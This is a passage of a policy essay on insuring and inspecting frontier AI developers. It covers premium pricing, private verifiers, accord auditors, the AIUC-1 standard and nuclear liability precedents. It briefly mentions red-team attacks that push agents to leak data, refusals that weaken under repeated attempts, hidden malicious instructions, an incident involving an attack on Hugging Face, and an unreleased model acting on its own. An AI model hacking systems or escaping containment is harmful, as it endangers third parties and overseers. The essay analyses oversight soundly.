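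Correlated losses are a different problem because they make part of the premium depend on someone else's conduct. A shop that uses a popular model pays for the chance that the model fails everywhere at once, and can't lower that charge by supervising its own agent better. The company that trains the model can reduce the risk, so a charge for correlated losses would do more good in the developer's premium than in its customers' premiums.

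The technology also changes between policy renewals. Trout and colleagues report that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's index of AI incidents grew by about 100 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350 per cent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 per cent in two years. Over roughly the same period, the worst incidents became more costly. An insurer relying on old data would overestimate how often AI fails and underestimate how much a failure costs. Trout and colleagues concede that the indices are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident, so the 80 per cent figure is rough at best.

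The insurer must also be able to tell how careful each developer is. If it can't, it charges careful and careless developers the same premium, and the careful ones may decide the cover isn't worth the price. Insurers call this adverse selection, because the clients who stay are the worse risks. A legal mandate would stop careful developers from leaving but would make them subsidise the others. Testers can measure at least some of the differences in care. Trout and colleagues describe researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The models were of similar age and ability, but the results varied widely, apparently because some companies had much better safeguards.

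### How insurers have priced dangers without much history

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent for pricing AI risk through premiums. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 1981 analysis found that nuclear insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years. The official Rasmussen report of 1975 had estimated one in 20,000. A retrospective study in 1992 found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

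A premium can imply a probability. If a policy pays $160 million after an accident and $400,000 of the yearly premium is for expected claims, the insurer is treating the chance of an accident as 1 in 400 a year. But the analyst has to separate that $400,000 from the charge for uncertainty, or an insurer that charges more because it is uncertain will seem to have better information about the risk. Comparing the insurers' implied probability with the official report's estimate would also flatter the insurers if they had set those premiums after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because the report was written before it.

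American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US nuclear plants, sends engineers to inspect each site and give it a rating that can add a surcharge to its premium. The ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports and with an industry safety index that is mostly kept private, so they seem to reflect real differences in safety. Although the pool has the advantages of a monopoly, a small number of plants and a technology that changes slowly, it offers little more cover after inflation than it did in 1957. It has priced the first part of a nuclear loss well, but others bear any loss beyond that.

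Insurers did much worse at pricing terrorism. Before September 2001, US insurers generally included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The price rose because insurers suddenly focused on attacks of a scale they had not considered before, not because the airport had become comparably more careless. Insurers now use terrorism models, and there is evidence that prices vary between economic sectors, although underwriters have little confidence in the models.

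*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognised it, even if they can't measure it precisely. The coronavirus pandemic fits this conclusion. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped well, while insurers covering businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Insurers have only partly recognised the danger from AI. They have certainly heard that an AI agent might attack a hospital, but they may not have worked out which of their ordinary policies would have to pay.

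Cyber insurance shows why insurers can be profitable without pricing each client's risk. In 2017 the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks caused insured losses of about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims that year, below the industry's usual target of 40 to 60 per cent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* takes this as evidence that cyber insurers price catastrophes fairly well in total. But some of the largest NotPetya claims, including one of about $1.4 billion by the drug company Merck, were under property policies, which weakens that evidence. The article also acknowledges that good totals are little evidence of how well insurers price individual clients. An insurer that charged every client the same premium would score 0 even in a very profitable year.

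### Pricing from simulated tests

An insurer without a useful loss history can generate its own evidence with simulated tests, which often underlie AI policies. Trout and colleagues explain how the results could be used to set a price. Testers first run the system on tasks like those it will do in practice to estimate how often it fails, then attack it to find out how bad a failure could be. The insurer multiplies the failure rate by the cost of a failure and by how much the client will use the system, then adjusts for the client's safeguards, its industry and the risk of correlated losses.

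Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent leaks a customer's details in 50 of 500,000 simulated tasks. The agent will handle 2 million real tasks a year, so the insurer expects 200 leaks, which at $2,000 each would cost $400,000. The retailer then adds a filter, and when the tests are repeated the agent leaks details in 10 tasks. The expected cost falls to $80,000, and the insurer can cut the premium by $320,000 without waiting for real leaks. In this case, the premium would score close to 1.

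The method works because the failure is common enough to show up in a test. When a large number of trials produces no failures, the usual rule of thumb is that the failure rate is below three divided by the number of trials, with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose a developer's agents do a billion tasks a year and have a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing the trillion-dollar catastrophe, which is one catastrophe per trillion tasks. To show by testing alone that the risk was no higher, the insurer would need about 3 trillion tests without a failure.

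A more practical test for extreme dangers is to attack a model and see what it will do. Trout and colleagues argue that if a system won't transfer money or release sensitive data even under sustained attack, the worst losses it could cause are smaller. That is reasonable, but the attackers may have missed a method that works. The researchers themselves say that a model which refuses a dangerous request at first often refuses less firmly by the tenth attempt, and that insurers must repeat the tests regularly as models and attacks change. They also suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests, which no private insurer could run. An insurer might learn from those scores which of two models was more dangerous, but not whether the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

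### The winner's curse

Competition usually keeps premiums close to the cost of the risk, but it can push them too low when nobody knows that cost. The developer buys from the insurer with the lowest quote, which is often the one that has underestimated the risk most, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

Suppose five insurers study the developer in the example, whose true expected insured loss is $61 million. They estimate it at $30 million, $45 million, $60 million, $75 million and $95 million, which average to the true figure. Each adds $39 million for capital and expenses, so the quotes run from $69 million to $134 million, and the developer takes the lowest. The winning insurer collects $31 million a year less than the $100 million it needs to cover expected losses, capital and expenses. It probably won't find out soon, because it will pay no claims in about nine years out of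 ten.

The winner's curse also obscures differences in safety between developers. A developer that halved its chance of the $500 million accident should pay $25 million less in premiums. But the five quotes for the same developer differ by up to $65 million, so it would often save more by finding an optimistic insurer than by becoming safer.

Experienced insurers raise their quotes because they know that winning a bid suggests they underestimated the risk. Higher quotes restore their profit but don't help them tell safer clients from riskier ones. Sharing test results and incident data would narrow the range of insurers' estimates. A single insurer for the whole industry, as in nuclear power, would end the bidding but have no rival to keep its prices down.

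Insurers may also underprice deliberately. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that some competitors will accept low premiums in a new market to win customers and collect loss data sooner. It also cites the suggestion that underwriters underprice risks whose claims take years to arrive, because their successors will have to deal with the claims. A legislator can limit underpricing by accepting policies only from insurers with high financial-strength ratings, since an insurer that charges too little could lose its high rating.

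Surveys cited by Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers may already be too optimistic about AI. Nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap is large enough to be worrying, even though the two surveys asked different people different questions and underwriters may have chosen better clients than average.

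### Evidence from actual premiums

The available figures for frontier AI are estimates of what insurers might charge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests, based on conversations with insurers, that a policy covering catastrophes caused by a frontier developer, with a limit of up to a few hundred million dollars, would cost about 6 to 10 per cent of that limit each year.

| Type of cover | Price as a share of the limit | Yearly premium for $300 million of cover |
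|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI catastrophe (expected) | 6–10% | $18–30 million |
| Technology errors and omissions (typical) | 0.3–3% | $0.9–9 million |
| Cyber (typical) | 0.05–0.5% | $0.15–1.5 million |

If insurers aimed to pay out half of their premiums in claims, a premium of 10 per cent of the limit would imply that they expected to lose 5 per cent of the limit in an average year. That is high for a policy meant only for catastrophes, and it probably reflects uncertainty more than any specific forecast. The figures show that cover would be expensive, but not that a careful developer would pay less than a careless one.

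Most insured AI risk has no separate price to examine because it is covered by ordinary policies that do not mention AI. A business with such a policy generally pays no more if it supervises its AI agents badly. Excluding AI from these policies would at least force insurers to sell and price AI cover separately. But the broker Marsh wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 to oppose exclusions, and Hindustan Times reports that Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes one. If insurers give in without charging for AI, clients will keep their cover and the risk will remain unpriced.

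The evidence that safer clients pay less comes from other kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues report that engineering reviews can change a nuclear plant's premium by up to about 40 per cent. Anaesthetists who adopted safer practices got reductions of 15 to 25 per cent, and cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security. Trout and colleagues recommend similar discounts for AI, but this is not evidence that any developer has received one.

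If expected claims make up half of a premium, a 25 per cent discount passes on the whole saving from halving them. A discount that large seems to conflict with Schwarcz and Wolff's finding that cyber insurers set premiums mostly by revenue and industry. Both can be true if insurers start from revenue and then give a discount for a few controls that are easy to check, such as a second login step. That discount rewards a client for having the control, whether or not it prevents many losses at that company.

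The results of careful cyber underwriting are hard to interpret. The best quarter of cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than the market average, which might mean that they make their clients safer, choose safer clients or charge more. A survey of German businesses found that losses at insured companies rose by about 70 per cent over four years, compared with 250 per cent across the economy, but companies that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with. Car insurance provides better evidence. In a US study, drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and then became 30 per cent safer still. People seem to take more care when an insurer can watch their conduct closely and reward it.

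Outsiders may struggle to learn whether the same thing happens with AI developers, because insurers tend to introduce cover for new risks through the surplus-lines market, where they generally don't have to file their prices with state regulators. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect the number of AI policies, the premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims. These totals would show whether insurers were charging enough overall. To find out whether insurers were pricing each developer's risk, a regulator could require an insurer to quote the same developer twice, once for its present practices and once assuming a named safeguard. The difference between the quotes would be the numerator of the score, and the regulator could calculate it before any accident.

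### Rough prices, deductibles and refusals

A premium may be useful without being exact, because some safeguards protect against small and large accidents alike. Suppose better containment halves the chance of all three accidents in the example. Society saves $575 million a year, and the insurer's expected payout falls by $30.5 million. If the insurer passes that saving on, the developer will buy containment costing $30 million, which also lowers the risk of catastrophe. But a $20 million filter that prevents only the smallest accident would save the developer $25 million in premiums, with less than a twentieth of the benefit to society. After costs, the filter leaves the developer $5 million better off and the containment only $0.5 million, so a developer that could afford just one would choose the filter.

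A deductible gives the developer a reason to reduce risk even if the insurer doesn't notice the reduction. With a $100 million deductible, the developer would itself pay a fifth of the cost of a $500 million accident, so halving a 10% annual chance of one would save it an average of $5 million a year, whatever happened to its premium. It is debatable whether insurance deserves credit for this incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the legal scholars Abraham and Schwarcz regard a deductible as simply the absence of insurance, and they are right that the incentive comes from liability the developer has kept. But legislators who make insurance compulsory can set the deductible, and so decide how much liability the developer keeps.

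Insurers can also require a safeguard instead of offering a discount for it. Cyber insurers that can't calculate a fair discount for a second login step can still refuse to cover companies without one, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that AI insurers could do the same with defences against malicious instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. Setting a requirement takes less knowledge than setting a price, because the insurer only has to be confident that the safeguard is worth having. But the policy limit still caps the insurer's losses. If a $100 million measure against catastrophe lowers the insurer's expected payout by only $0.5 million, the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it, particularly if the client can go to a rival that doesn't require it.

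An insurer's refusal to cover a company is also evidence about that company's risk if the insurer accepts similar clients. A refusal can also affect executives personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, suggested that a safety problem reported inside a company under the industry's voluntary accord might in some circumstances let an insurer deny directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives from personal liability. Executives who might have to pay damages from their own savings have a strong reason to fix a known danger, whatever the company's premium. But that risk could also discourage staff from writing the danger down.

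### Moderate losses and extreme ones

Premiums could price much of the frequent, moderate harm from AI. Businesses that use agents are numerous enough to produce useful loss data, testers can reproduce many of the agents' failures, and the losses fit within policies that insurers already sell. Setting a good price for frontier developers is possible but harder, because there are so few of them that insurers would have to rely almost entirely on tests and inspections. The evidence from cars, nuclear plants and cyber insurance makes such pricing plausible but does not show that AI insurers already do it.

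*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies in which pollution insurance reduced serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from underground storage tanks, but did little to reduce routine emissions or even increased them. A leaking tank can bankrupt a petrol station, but it isn't an extreme loss for an insurer, which can pay for the clean-up and has thousands of other tanks to compare it with. Pricing depends on whether the loss fits under the policy limit and happens often enough, across all clients, for the insurer to measure how much care reduces losses.

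AI catastrophes fail both conditions, and insurance spreads very little of the loss they cause. In the trillion-dollar accident, the insurer pays $1 billion, or 0.1% of the loss, and most of the rest falls on the victims unless taxpayers step in. A premium based on that $1 billion gives the developer almost no reason to prevent the catastrophe.

Even a perfectly priced premium for moderate losses would not slow a race between developers. The $25 million that a developer could save in the example is less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. To save that much, a company would buy a $10 million filter but would not delay a new model by a day.

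## Choosing the inspector: government, private verifier or insurer

If premiums give developers so little reason to prevent a catastrophe, somebody has to inspect the companies and judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Government evaluators could do this, as they would under the SAFE AI Act. So could a private company that checks developers for a fee, or an insurer that must pay if the developer causes harm.

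| | Government evaluator | Private verifier | Liability insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The developer | The developer, through its premium |
| Access | Whatever the law compels | Whatever the law or its contract requires | Whatever the developer will show to get cover |
| What it loses by approving a dangerous model | Reputation and political support | Reputation, clients and possibly its licence | Claims, up to the policy limit |
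| What it can forbid | Anything the law lets it stop | Nothing directly, but it can refuse a certificate | Nothing directly, but it can refuse or cancel cover |

Government inspectors have no client to please, but they also don't bear the losses from their mistakes. The public will blame an official who clears a model that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone notices what society loses when an official delays a safe one. That encourages caution, unless the official answers to a president who wants models released quickly. Private inspectors need legal backing to stop a developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent danger would tell the Commerce Secretary, who could halt the model. An insurer's refusal to provide cover stops a developer only where the law requires insurance.

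### How private verification would work

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed what they call regulatory markets. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must hire one but may choose which, and may switch.

Suppose a government decides that AI models must not help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. It licenses three independent verification organisations, after checking their expertise and independence from the industry. Each designs its own inspection. One might attack a model for six weeks before release, while another installs software that monitors the developer all year. A developer compares their prices and methods, hires one and gives it access. The verifier lists the faults it finds and certifies the developer once it has fixed them. The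 government then watches how each verifier's clients perform and withdraws the licence of any verifier whose clients do badly.

Private verification is attractive because officials need not know how to test a frontier model, and competing verifiers may find better tests than an agency would. But officials can judge verifiers by results only when the harm is common. Suppose each client of a lax verifier has a 4 per cent chance a year of causing a serious accident, and each client of a strict one has a 1 per cent chance. If each verifier has two clients, the strict one has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after five years, and the lax one still has a 66 per cent chance. To tell them apart, officials would have to assess the quality of the inspections, and for that they would need to know how to test a frontier model.

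*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary private verification. Developers who join would be shielded from lawsuits over misuse of their models, but would lose that protection if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. A public commission would license the verifiers, investigate them and periodically decide whether to renew their licences, but it would have no broad power to write rules. Each verifier would audit its clients once a year.

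Ball would have verifiers oversee the whole company, because developers update their models almost weekly. Such an inspector could examine internal use and research practices, which a release licence does not cover. However, a developer with something to hide can decline to join and give up only the legal protection.

### State laws on verifiers and auditors

Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote it. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would let developers earn protection from lawsuits by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed that session, but according to a later report it became law on 9 September, so its status needs checking.

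The 2025 text of another California bill, AB 1405, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would list them publicly and take complaints about misconduct. This would make auditors easier to hold to account, but being listed wouldn't show that an auditor can recognise a dangerous model.

Connecticut has gone furthest with private verifiers, according to Weil. A law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot. A verifier's certificate will help a company in court but won't fully protect it, which is close to treating certification as evidence of reasonable care. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

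Illinois has chosen independent audits. How much an audit achieves depends on the document the auditor checks against. A developer audited against a safety framework it wrote itself can pass by promising little.

### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

In September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, partly to ensure that they do not hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix any problems.

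On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet by then. An auditor who starts on time may therefore spend the first month without agreed minimum standards to audit against.

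The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither establishes a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method, although the companies are to meet regularly to set standards. Without a common method, one company's clean report will be hard to compare with another's. The auditor can't forbid anything, and its report goes to the board of the company that pays it. This is still better than a company checking only its own work, because if the auditor is willing to put a warning in writing, directors who have read it will find it harder to claim later that they did not know.

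### Whether developers would choose lenient verifiers

Weil expects that many AI verifiers would not be willing to be strict with developers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies competed for their business by giving generous ratings. He thinks AI verifiers would face the same pressure because they would depend on repeat business from the developers they clear.

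Suppose, using invented figures, that a verifier earns $5 million a year in profit from a developer whose model has a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing a $500 million accident. If the verifier refuses a certificate, the developer will go to a rival. If it grants one and the accident happens, the government will revoke the verifier's licence, which is worth $100 million in future profit. The verifier therefore grants the certificate, because doing so costs it an average of $2 million a year and refusing costs it $5 million.

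Supporters of private verifiers reply that the threat of losing a licence keeps verifiers honest. Weil answers that a government able to second-guess technical judgments and resist powerful companies would have little need to hire verifiers. This slightly overstates the point, because a small public team that rechecks one inspection in ten needs fewer experts than an agency that does all ten, though they must be just as good.

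Ball replies that if the commission revokes a verifier's licence, all its clients lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid a verifier known to be lenient with others. But suppose the protection is worth $200 million to a developer, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that another client's accident will lead the commission to revoke the verifier's licence. Choosing the lenient verifier then costs the developer an average of $4 million a year. A company with Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 takes in about $90 million a day, so even a few days' earlier release would outweigh that expected loss.

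The commission might also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence. In 2005 US prosecutors decided not to indict the accounting firm KPMG over its tax shelters, and many observers thought one reason was that Arthur Andersen's collapse three years earlier had left only four large auditors. If two verifiers served five frontier developers, revoking one licence could remove legal protection from about half the industry.

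A better remedy may be to stop developers choosing their own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this approach in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

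Rechecking would be harder for AI because judging a frontier model is much harder than measuring smoke. But assigning verifiers and pooling their fees would be simple with only about five frontier developers. This would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Ball value, although verifiers could still compete for the regulator's approval.

### Giving the inspector money to lose

Weil prefers to make the inspector pay for its mistakes. An insurer that covered the $500 million accident in the example would expect to pay $10 million a year in claims. It would have to cover that in the premium, insist on repairs or refuse coverage. It could hire the same specialists as a verifier, or pay an independent testing firm. The testing firm would answer to a client that loses money if the tests are wrong.

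Supporters of verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories as proof that a private certifier can stay honest while manufacturers pay it. Weil points out that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment could cause fires in the buildings they covered. It earned its authority while it was accountable to those insurers. Car insurers similarly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

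A government that used insurers as inspectors would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge models. Insurers can be lenient too, however. A developer chooses its insurer, and because of the winner's curse it may end up with one that approves unsafe practices for years before a claim arrives. Insurers also commonly pass part of a risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. If the inspecting insurer keeps only a tenth of the loss, its expected cost in the example falls from $10 million a year to $1 million, less than the verifier stood to lose. A rule that relies on insurers as inspectors should therefore make them keep a substantial share of each loss.

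For extreme catastrophes, Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. A bond could give verifiers more at stake too. If the verifier in the example had to post $250 million and forfeit it after an accident, granting the certificate would cost it $7 million a year on average, and it would refuse. Few testing firms could raise that much, and one that did would be taking on much the same risk as an insurer.

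### Whether insurers reduce harm

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the optimistic case that insurers often do a regulator's work by setting standards, monitoring clients and investigating accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarises why this can be profitable. Once an insurer has fixed a premium, every loss it prevents adds to its profit. Safer clients also cost less to cover, so the insurer can win customers with lower prices, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice. Car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

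In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical, partly because competitors can take the benefit of an insurer's safety work. Suppose an insurer spends $2 million working out how to stop a client's AI agents leaking data, and expected claims fall by $1 million a year. When the policy comes up for renewal, a rival that spent nothing can offer a premium $1 million lower. The first insurer recovers only half its money and has less reason to try again. Evidence from Switzerland fits this argument. Some regions there give a public insurer a monopoly on insuring buildings, and the monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

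Insurers can also cut their claims without making anyone safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them to avoid lawsuits rather than to treat staff better. Other research found that insurers covering company directors often did little to limit corporate misconduct. One study of car insurance found strong evidence that drivers took less care once insured.

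Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from laws that made whole industries insure, because the results cannot be explained by careful companies being more likely to choose cover. The economist Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post a bond or insure against environmental costs. About 6 per cent of producers, mainly small companies that tended to have poor environmental records, left the market almost at once. Environmental outcomes then improved sharply, including groundwater contamination. This supports compulsory cover, but less clearly supports using insurers as inspectors, because some of the improvement came from risky companies closing when they could no longer leave those costs to others, which did not depend on insurers inspecting wells.

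The two camps disagree mainly about how often insurers succeed, so both can accept most of these findings. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, even the sceptics agree that insurers that specialise in one industry can be quite effective.

### The conditions for success, and the verdict on AI

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tries to predict when insurance will reduce harm. It starts with how far a company's care falls short of what would be best for society, because insurers can improve care only where there is a shortfall. It then compares how much care the company drops because it is insured with how much the insurer makes it add.

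Suppose a developer ought to spend $100 million a year on safety, but competition and the prospect of bankruptcy have reduced its spending to $60 million. Once insured, it relaxes and cuts another $10 million, but the insurer's conditions add $30 million. Insurance has helped by raising its spending to $80 million. If the developer had instead been spending $95 million, it might cut $10 million once insured, and the insurer might identify only $5 million of worthwhile measures to require. Insurance would then do harm by lowering its spending to $90 million.

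On this reasoning, insurers are most useful against large, rare accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers already punish companies whose products hurt them. Insurers also try harder when a few large clients hold most of the risk. People in the industry told the author, Cristian Trout, that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutual insurers, which their clients own, do best. Insurers struggle with harm that takes decades to appear, criminals who adapt, and technology that changes quickly.

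An insurer's incentive to improve safety also depends on the form of liability. Under negligence, courts in practice often compare a company with the rest of its industry. A single insurer covering every developer would gain by bringing the worst ones up to the usual standard, but it might lose by funding research that raised the whole industry's standard, because its clients could then face more claims. Strict liability removes this problem because developers pay for the harm they cause whether or not they met the standard.

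Frontier AI meets several of these conditions. There are few developers, much of the danger falls on strangers, and founders tend to be optimistic. Fast-changing technology and deliberate misuse count against it. Trout concludes that insurers could reduce harm considerably but won't by default, and that a badly designed mandate would achieve little. If many companies had to buy around $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents, insurers would compete to sell it, exclude catastrophes where they could, and learn about the remaining risks from claims as they came in, while the largest developers would self-insure.

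He would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, covering named catastrophes with limits of at least $2 billion. They could not use captives, which are insurers they wholly own, because a captive does little to correct its parent's optimism or urge to race. Nor could they buy a small first layer of cover from an outside insurer and get the rest from a captive. He expects ordinary insurers to stop offering cover somewhere past $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, or the government would make insurers cover them jointly. Either way, a single specialised institution would inspect every frontier developer.

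A $2 billion limit is still tiny beside a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so the premium would price that catastrophe little better than a $1 billion policy would. Trout's case depends more on the idea that an institution that could lose $2 billion, and that exists only to watch a handful of companies, would hire people to think about catastrophe full-time. That seems plausible, though the evidence is mostly from nuclear power and conversations with insurers. Trout may also underrate the risk that if all the developers believe the danger is small, the mutual they own will probably believe it too.

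### What cyber insurance suggests about AI

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, since it also deals with fast-changing software and attackers who adapt. Insurers started with small policies full of exclusions and expanded them slowly. Decades later, the vast majority of cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, although a few large insurers sell larger policies and invest in modelling and preventing losses.

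Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the disappointing parts of this history by pricing risk crudely and relying on exclusions to limit their losses. Trout replies that a government agency would find the risk just as hard to judge.

A more serious problem appears after a breach, when insurers often send in lawyers to manage the response and the lawyers hire the technical investigators. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* and found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, because people suing over the breach might later obtain the report. The insurer saves money on that claim, but the client and everyone with the same weakness learn less about how to prevent another breach.

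That would be worse for AI, where serious incidents are still rare and there is a lot to learn from each one. An insurer with $500 million at stake might have advised OpenAI not to let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. Legislators could require the report and bar its use in lawsuits over the same incident, as the law does for aviation accident reports, so that the insurer would lose nothing by allowing it.

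### The AIUC standard

One company is already trying to combine the verifier with the insurer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, launched a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. The company says the standard covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An independent auditor checks a business's policies and safeguards. Testers also attack the agent, for example by trying to make it leak data, invent facts or give harmful answers. A certificate lasts a year, but the business must repeat the technical tests at least every three months.

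Quarterly testing has an advantage over a yearly audit, but it may still be too infrequent. At the pace Trout and colleagues report, the length of task an agent can complete alone grows by about two-thirds between quarterly tests.

The standard's main limit is that it covers only agents that a business sells or uses. It sets no conditions for training a frontier model or using one internally. Its section on society requires safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and weapons development, which testers can check by seeing what the finished product refuses to do. Those tests provide little evidence of whether the model's developer could contain an unreleased model that started acting on its own. A certificate for one of OpenAI's commercial products would not have protected against the attack on Hugging Face.

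AIUC also has a commercial interest in the standard because it sells insurance connected to it. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers treat audits against such standards as a sign of lower risk, perhaps as a minimum condition of cover, and that governments recognise effective private standards in regulatory guidance or purchasing rules. Four of the report's listed authors work for AIUC. Others come from universities, insurers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Fathom, and according to the report, most of them don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

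Weil's argument implies that a certifier that also sells insurance should set a stricter standard, because it pays when a certified agent fails. This holds only if the certifier itself bears much of the loss. If other insurers supply most of the money, the certifier may gain more from issuing many certificates than it loses from issuing a few bad ones. A regulator considering whether to recognise AIUC-1 or a rival standard should ask whose capital backs the policies and publish how often certified agents cause claims.

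### Dividing the work

An insurer is probably the best inspector for accidents it can pay for, provided it keeps a substantial share of the loss. For larger catastrophes, a verifier's fee and an insurer's policy limit are both too small to make either careful enough, so a public authority has to be able to assess the risk itself. Relying on private inspectors in the meantime could make that harder, because effective private regulation may discourage a government from building its own expertise, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* acknowledges. The paper responds that insurers can also try out measures that later become public rules, as they did with the airbag, and that the threat of government intervention helps keep private regulators effective. But a government without expertise could not recognise a good private rule or credibly threaten to intervene.

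The government could build that expertise by working alongside private inspectors. It could assign a verifier to each frontier developer, pay it from a common fund, and send the same report to the regulator and the insurer. Developers would then face one main inspection instead of three. Because a mistake in that inspection could mislead everyone who relied on it, the regulator would recheck a sample of the tests. It would also do the classified tests itself.

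Congress could begin with the auditors that companies are hiring under the White House accord. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law, and the companies will already have given those auditors access. A statute could let the Commerce Department appoint future auditors and receive their reports.

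## Paying for losses larger than private insurers can cover

Even a well-inspected developer may cause more damage than its insurer has agreed to pay for. Private cover for a frontier developer may run out at around $500 million, so lawmakers have to decide whether the developer, its rivals, investors, taxpayers or the victims bear the rest. The United States settled this question for nuclear power in 1957, and several proposals for AI use that arrangement as their starting point.

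### Nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act encouraged companies to build nuclear plants by capping what they would owe the public after an accident. In return, it ensured that money would be available to pay claims up to the cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, gives the amounts as of July 2025 in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

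Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that adds about $15 billion. A 5 per cent surcharge can add another $7.9 million per reactor, bringing the total, including the site's private insurance, to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide whether to pay for more relief. The act does not specify where that money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Operators pay their share in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. The instalments protect operators from a sudden large bill but could delay compensation for victims.

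Operators make the same shared payment for every large reactor, regardless of who was at fault, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). After a $10 billion accident, private insurance would pay $500 million and operators would owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors, including the one that caused the accident. The operator at fault would still lose more than the others, because it would also have lost a reactor.

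No American nuclear accident has used the shared money, so nobody knows how well that layer would work after a large one. The private layer worked quickly in a fairly small case, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost insurers about $71 million in claims and litigation, roughly half of the $140 million then available. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

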